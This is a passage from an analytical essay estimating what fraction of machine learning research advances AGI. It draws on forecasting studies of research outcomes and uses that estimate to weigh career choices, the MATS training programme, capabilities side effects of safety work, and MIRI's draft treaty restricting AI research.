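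Test-of-time awards aren't an independent check on citations, because many conferences draw up their nominations partly from lists of the most cited papers, as *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) notes. It found that 25 of 40 winners ranked first among their highly cited contemporaries. *CausalCite* (2023) compared each of 72 winners from ten AI conferences with ten randomly chosen papers from the same conference and year. Its own measure of influence had a correlation of 0.64 with winning, which it reports as 30% better than citation counts, so the correlation for citations was about 0.49.

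### Why influence is a poor stand-in

Most of this evidence uses citations because they are easy to count, but a citation doesn't show that a paper brought AGI closer. Researchers cite a dataset every time they use it, and they often cite a survey instead of the twenty papers it describes. Papers on popular topics also attract more citations because more people work on those topics. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* warns that these differences in popularity can affect its correlations for broad conferences.

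Popularity can also make reviewers look better at prediction than they are. Huang found that, relative to later disruptiveness, reviewers overrated papers on text-to-video generation and vision Transformers and underrated papers on quantum machine learning. If reviewers prefer fashionable topics and papers on those topics get more citations, scores will predict citations even if reviewers can't tell a good paper on a topic from a bad one.

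A paper's importance can also take years to show. Three years after it was published, Collobert and Weston's paper would have looked of interest to only a few researchers. The 2014 combustion compiler in Barnett's catalogue became useful to language-model developers much later. A paper from 2026 might likewise matter only once somebody builds a system that needs it.

### Can anyone predict which idea will work?

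Foresight can also be studied by asking which of two methods will perform better, which an experiment can settle. Wen, Si and colleagues (a different team from the one that retested optimisers) did this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), using pairs of ideas from conference papers. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared both ideas on at least three benchmarks, and the winner was the idea that did better on more of them. The forecaster read descriptions of both ideas with the results removed.

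Twenty-five researchers made predictions about 45 pairs on language-related topics, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right 48.9% of the time. Counting only the researcher who turned out to be most accurate on each topic raised this to 60.0%. Individual answers matched the majority 75.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 68.75% expected if all five people had tossed coins.

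Wen, Si and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search for earlier papers. On the same 45 pairs, this system was right 29 times (64.4%) and the researchers 22 times, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be luck. The full test of 1,585 pairs is better evidence. Each pair had at least one idea from after the model's training data ended, and the system was right 77% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

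It is less clear what the system had learned to predict. The winner of each pair was the idea that did better in a published table, but retests have shown that many published advantages shrink or disappear when both methods are tuned equally. The new method also usually wins in the paper that introduces it. Wen, Si and colleagues checked whether the system favoured newer, longer or more mathematical ideas and found that it mostly didn't, but they couldn't rule out other shortcuts.

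The best test of this used 35 unpublished ideas, which researchers had implemented for a separate study, spending about 103 hours on each. In 33 cases, either the idea or a baseline clearly won. The system predicted the winner in 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. After training, a model with only 8 billion parameters chose the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. In their main test, however, the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model could learn which kinds of method were winning at the time, information that real forecasters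 don't have. Mule and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to newer ideas from other fields.

Choosing between two given ideas is much easier than finding a rare important paper. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) set a more open task. A model read the literature on a topic up to a certain date and proposed up to five ideas, and another model judged whether later papers had pursued them. Qwen2.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1, but its forecasts were also broader, and broad forecasts are more likely to come true. Even a precise forecast would predict only what researchers do next, which may not be the important work.

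Experts can probably rank papers roughly, and trained models may do it somewhat better. None of these studies shows that anyone can reliably identify the few papers that will count.

### A study that starts before the answer is known

An estimate of the share doesn't require anyone to name them, though. It only requires probabilities that are right on average. A study could collect these for new papers and check them later:

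1. Fix a list of papers, such as everything that certain conferences and preprint sites published in 2026, and draw a stratified sample.
2. Write down the criterion. It might be that within five years the developers of at least one of ten named model families report using a method the paper introduced.
3. Ask several raters for a probability for each paper. They should work independently and not see authors' names.
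4. Add up the average probabilities, giving each paper a weight for the number of papers it represents.
5. After five years, and again after ten, find out which papers met the criterion and score the raters.

Several raters are necessary because individuals agree little. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.16 between pairs of reviewers' scores at a neuroscience conference. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the correlation between the averages of two groups of *k* raters is *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.16, the averages correlate at 0.49 for groups of five and 0.79 for groups of twenty.

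The scoring rule matters because most papers won't meet the criterion. Suppose one paper in 1,000 does. One rater gives every paper a probability of 0.1%, which is exactly right on average, and another gives every paper zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is 0.000999 for the first rater and 0.001 for the second, so it hardly separates them. The logarithmic score is better. For each paper it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the rater gave to what happened, as in a language model's loss. Summed over the 1,000 papers, it is about 7.9 for the first rater and infinite for the second, because the second gave the successful paper a probability of zero.

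The table shows how the estimate works for ten invented papers with invented probabilities.

| Invented paper | Average probability of meeting the criterion |
|---|---|
| Attention method that uses less memory | 4% |
| Optimiser tested on a 1-billion-parameter language model | 3% |
| Filter for pretraining text | 2% |
| Reward method for training models to reason | 1.5% |
| Study of how a network stores facts | 0.5% |
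| Theorem about the convergence of a training method | 0.3% |
| Robot that learns to grasp tools | 0.3% |
| Generator of realistic faces | 0.2% |
| Method for sharing hospital data privately | 0.1% |
| Network that outlines tumours in scans | 0.1% |
| Total | 12% |

If the raters had to label each paper yes or no, they would answer no ten times, and the estimated share would be zero. Adding up the probabilities instead gives 0.12 expected successes. The most likely outcome for these ten papers is still that none succeeds, but 1,000 papers with the same mix of probabilities would produce 0.12 × 100 = 12 successes on average.

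The weights matter as well. Suppose the first four papers represent 2,000 papers on training language models, and the other six represent 18,000 papers on everything else. The average probabilities in the two groups are 2.625% and 0.25%, so the estimate is

2,000 × 2.625% + 18,000 × 0.25% = 52.5 + 45 = 97.5 papers,

or 0.49% of the 20,000. Nearly half of the total comes from papers that each have a chance of 0.5% or less.

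This supports the complexity theorist's view that even narrow work helps in expectation, but only if the small probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about one in 400 of the papers rated at 0.25% succeeds. Few people can tell a 0.25% chance from a 0.025% chance by intuition, yet using the lower figure for the second group would cut its contribution from 45 papers to 4.5. The NeurIPS backtest gives some reason to suspect that raters would guess too high. It found about one paper in 2,900, a fourteenth of the invented estimate, although it covered only two models.

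The next study could use the results after five years to correct its ratings. If papers rated at around 1% had succeeded only 0.3% of the time, it could multiply such ratings by 0.3. Checking the lowest ratings takes a lot of papers. Among 1,200 papers rated at 0.25%, about three should succeed if the raters are right, and 0.3 on average if they are ten times too optimistic. If none succeeded, that would be fairly good evidence that the raters were too optimistic, since it would happen only about 5% of the time with accurate ratings.

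A language model whose training data ended years ago could offer a shortcut, because it can rate papers whose outcomes people already know. But old models may be poor raters. GPT-3.5, whose data ended in September 2021, reached only 53.7% accuracy after Wen, Si and colleagues trained it on their pairs.

Adding probabilities also treats every success as equally valuable. To estimate expected progress, a rater would multiply each probability by the logarithm of the gain. The attention paper's 4% chance of cutting compute by a factor of 1.02 gives an expected gain of 0.04 × ln 1.02, or about 0.0008. A narrow paper with a one-in-10,000 chance of a hundredfold gain has an expected gain of 0.0001 × ln 100, or about 0.0005, which is more than half as much. If its chance is really one in a million, its expected gain is about 1/170 of the attention paper's. A rater would need the results of some 30,000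 similar papers to tell those two chances apart.

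## What decisions depend on the share?

Some people have to act on a guess about the share long before a ten-year study could finish. Students who worry about AGI have to choose a field, and the programmes that train them have to guess where they will end up working. Safety researchers publish methods that may also make AI systems more capable. Some people also want governments to restrict research that leads toward AGI, which is more reasonable if the restrictions could exempt most of the field.

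### May someone who fears AGI work in machine learning?

If most machine learning research doesn't bring AGI closer, someone who fears AGI can work on tumour scans without worrying that they are hastening it. The counts of papers behind leading models mostly support this. If developers directly use one paper in 10,000 and every author has the same chance, a researcher who writes 30 papers has about a 0.3% chance that a leading model uses one of them. The chance is about 8% under the widest count for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which also includes the papers cited by those the developers used.

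But authors don't all have the same chance. An industry paper was about 25 times as likely as an academic one to appear in Barnett's catalogue. Someone who joins a company that builds leading models can also improve them without publishing anything, so the share of papers is a poor guide to the effect of taking that job. They might reply that somebody else would have taken it anyway, which is often true of an ordinary research post but less convincing for the rare people whose work matters most, and nobody knows beforehand who those people are.

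People who train new researchers face a harder version of the question. MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, prepares people for research on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Critics feared that such programmes would also supply talent for capabilities research. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, answered that one more median MATS scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 more median capabilities researchers, because most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation" and safety still had more easy problems to solve. He thought it very unlikely that a cohort would produce even one to five median capabilities researchers. By his estimate, five of them would cancel out the work of half to one safety scholar.

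*How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* contains no calculation, so a reader has to reconstruct what the figure assumes. Let *s* be the share of capabilities researchers whose work brings AGI closer, *h* the average harm that each of those researchers does, and *b* the good that one safety scholar does. The number of capabilities researchers that one scholar offsets is then

*R* = *b*/(*sh*).

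If *b* equals *h*, Kidd's 5 to 10 implies that 10 to 20% of capabilities researchers bring AGI closer. If a scholar does a tenth as much good, it implies 1 to 2%.

A smaller share makes MATS look even better only if *h* stays fixed. But people already know roughly how fast AI has progressed, and if fewer researchers produced that progress, each must have contributed more. The table compares the two assumptions for an invented field of 10,000 capabilities researchers. One unit is the good that one safety scholar does.

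| Share who bring AGI closer | *R* if each of them does 1 unit of harm | *R* if the whole field does 1,000 units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The share makes no difference in the last column. If a programme sends a random person into capabilities research, the expected harm is the field's total harm divided by the number of people in it, however unevenly they contribute. Using the median instead is misleading, because a programme can't ensure that the scholars who leave safety will all be median capabilities researchers. If fewer than half of capabilities researchers do any harm, the median one does none, and a useful safety scholar is worth infinitely many median capabilities researchers.

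Kidd's other reason is stronger. Suppose progress in a field grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it, so that one more person in a field of *N* adds about 1/*N*. If 1,000 people work on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, a new safety researcher adds ten times as much to safety as a new capabilities researcher adds to capabilities. The share cancels out here too, because if only 1% of the 10,000 are relevant, a recruit has a 1% chance of joining a group of 100, and the expected contribution is still 0.01 × 1/100 = 1/10,000. The tenfold ratio matches the top of Kidd's range, but the numbers behind it are invented. The argument also assumes that a given percentage gain in safety does as much good as the same gain in capabilities does harm.

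A bigger problem is that MATS scholars aren't typical. Kidd writes that mentors generally choose highly capable people who already work in AI, and a scholar who leaves safety might well join a leading company. If the ratio is between 5 and 10, the programme does more good than harm unless more than 83 to 91% of its scholars go into capabilities research. But if each scholar who did so caused 20 times as much harm as the average capabilities researcher, a ratio of 10 would fall to 0.5, and the programme would do net harm once more than a third of its scholars went into capabilities research.

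Kidd's partial answer is that most scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway. The median scholar was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also paid much less than an industry internship and required some knowledge of AI safety, partly to put off people who mainly wanted a career in AI.

Turning people away also has a downside. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, an influential 2022 memo opposed building a mass movement because it might dilute the quality of the field, and leading AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year. If companies can fill their posts anyway, a smaller training programme means fewer safety researchers without slowing AGI much. Training people for safety work therefore seems defensible even if some of them leave it. But the case depends on where they go and what they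 would have done otherwise, and the fact that most papers don't advance AGI adds little to it.

### Does safety research speed up AGI?

A low share also gives safety researchers little reassurance, because the figure of one in 10,000 is an average over all AI papers, including those on tumour scans. Many safety papers propose changes to language models, and developers of leading models are much more likely to use these than the findings of an average AI paper.

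Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call the side effect a capabilities externality. In their example, a researcher who wants to raise a model's score on a measure of safety might raise only that score, or might also raise the model's general ability. They consider improving both much less clearly good, because a more intelligent model may avoid accidents more easily but can also do more damage, either by itself or when people misuse it.

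Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model may become more truthful because it knows more, judges its own uncertainty better or is more honest. Knowing more is a general ability, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and on how well models judge their uncertainty. They also worry about training models on what users prefer, since users prefer smarter models. That worry applies to the methods that grew out of the 2017 paper on human preferences.

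Capabilities advances can also improve safety. Pretraining, for example, made models more robust to unusual inputs. A higher safety score may therefore show only that the model is more capable, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both. A researcher would test the method on a safety benchmark and on a measure of general ability, such as accuracy at classifying photographs, then report whether safety improved relative to general ability. More cautious researchers would look for methods that leave general ability almost unchanged.

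Hendrycks and Mazeika's main example is anomaly detection, noticing inputs unlike those a model trained on. Ordinary image classifiers tend to get better at this as they become more accurate. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually comes with two points of anomaly detection. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 5 of detection has then improved detection by only 1 point more than the 4 that would usually come with that gain in accuracy. They show that some methods improve detection with little effect on accuracy.

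They also speak loosely of a safety-capabilities ratio, which would be a bad target if taken literally. A method that adds 1 point of safety and 0.01 points of capability has a ratio of 100, while one that adds 50 points of safety and 1 point of capability has a ratio of 50, even though it makes the system far safer.

The test can also miss an externality that appears only in larger models or comes from an idea rather than a method. Ren and colleagues' capabilities score for language models is a broader measure than accuracy on photographs, but it has the same limits.

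Some safety researchers argue that they must build more capable systems because certain dangers appear only in those. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such systems, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. The second point weakens their own warning, because a safety researcher does little harm by making an advance that others would soon make, even if there is little reason to make it. The harm is greatest when the safety researcher is ahead of everyone else, which is most likely at a leading company. Hendrycks and Mazeika are also unconvinced that a team's good motives justify racing ahead. They doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the resources might do more good in safety research.

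A rough calculation can help someone decide whether to publish. A safety method with a 5% chance of adoption that would cut training compute by a factor of 1.02 has an expected gain in log efficiency of 0.05 × ln 1.02, or about 0.001. Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, and ln 2.8 is 1.03, so publishing the method would bring better methods forward by about eight hours. A method with a 10% chance of cutting compute by a factor of 1.5 would bring them forward by about two weeks. Both figures are too high if someone else would have found the method soon. A real improvement in safety seems to justify an eight-hour speedup, but a two-week speedup deserves some thought before publication.

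### Could governments restrict only the relevant research?

A low share sounds most useful to someone who wants to stop progress toward AGI by law, because banning one paper in 10,000 would hinder science very little. MIRI, which posted the draft that started the 2013 argument, now proposes restrictions of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would halt progress before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research.

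The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general cognitive abilities.

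Scher and colleagues include research because better methods would otherwise undo the limits on compute. They assume, based on Ho and colleagues, that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval. But methods might improve much more slowly under a cap, because the largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found grew with scale.

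A new international body would decide what to restrict. Its Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify restricted work as controlled (monitored) or prohibited. The body's director-general could change the boundaries immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but after thirty days the change would need approval from an Executive Council. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, each with a veto. National agencies would impose penalties.

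Limiting only the chips that researchers use would be simpler, since nobody would have to judge their ideas. Barnett tested this on the 36 innovations in his catalogue. About half would have fitted under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half under a limit of eight H100s, a widely used AI chip. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the halfway point at around 10²¹ FLOP and knows of no way to find every group of eight such chips. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At the draft's assumed speed, 16 H100s could do 10²¹ FLOP in about 18 hours.

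The Transformer was the most valuable innovation and also one of those that needed the least compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments in the Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same 16 chips could do in about 42 minutes. His figures leave out failed experiments, so the actual compute was higher, but researchers under a cap would waste less and choose ideas that need less compute. A cap might have more effect later, because if current trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically and probably need support from other measures, such as laws.

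A law would also require regulators to recognise important research early, which is difficult. The MIRI draft defines some prohibited work by its effects, for example methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for general-purpose AI. A regulator who read the Transformer paper in 2017 would have seen a better system for machine translation, which looks like a permitted application. A rule broad enough to cover it would also have covered many translation papers that never mattered to AGI. Scher suggests that researchers could register their plans for review, but concedes that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

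If one paper in 10,000 mattered, even a very good screen would mostly stop harmless work. Regulators who caught 80% of the important papers and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would stop about 125 unimportant papers for each important one.

Under one provision of the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. This needs much less foresight, because inspectors could wait until somebody tried to use an idea in a large model instead of having to recognise its importance when it first appeared. They would also have far fewer ideas to check by then. Llama 3, for example, used only 24 of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue. Scher considers this kind of review especially valuable, although it can't cover secret data centres. He also points out that many ideas fail at scale, so anyone who wants to improve a leading model has to run larger experiments, which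 are easier to detect.

Governments could also monitor researchers instead of papers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. They cite the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a leading model. The draft would let officials interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. This would work less well once most of the research was done by AI systems, which are easier to copy and hide than people.

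The restrictions would hinder science. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A ban on publication would also make false claims harder to catch, because researchers need detailed papers to retest published methods. Officials could block useful safety research if they decided that it advanced AI capabilities too much. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but the same body would grant them.

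As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American export rules that held back wider use of cryptography until 1996. The example is also a warning, since cryptography now protects ordinary payments and messages. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and that governments could abuse its powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower, or who doubts that the treaty would prevent secret projects, could reasonably reject it. In a later paper, Scher warns that careless enforcement could damage legitimate research and extend surveillance.

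The small share therefore helps a regulator much more if rules apply when developers adopt a method than if they apply when it is first published. A list of methods approved for large training runs would directly affect few people, but a ban on research would have to cover many papers to catch the few that advance general intelligence.

A milder proposal doesn't require anyone to sort research. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the ability to slow down if necessary and aren't calling for a pause. They don't name any kind of research to restrict, so their request doesn't depend on how many papers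 bring AGI closer.
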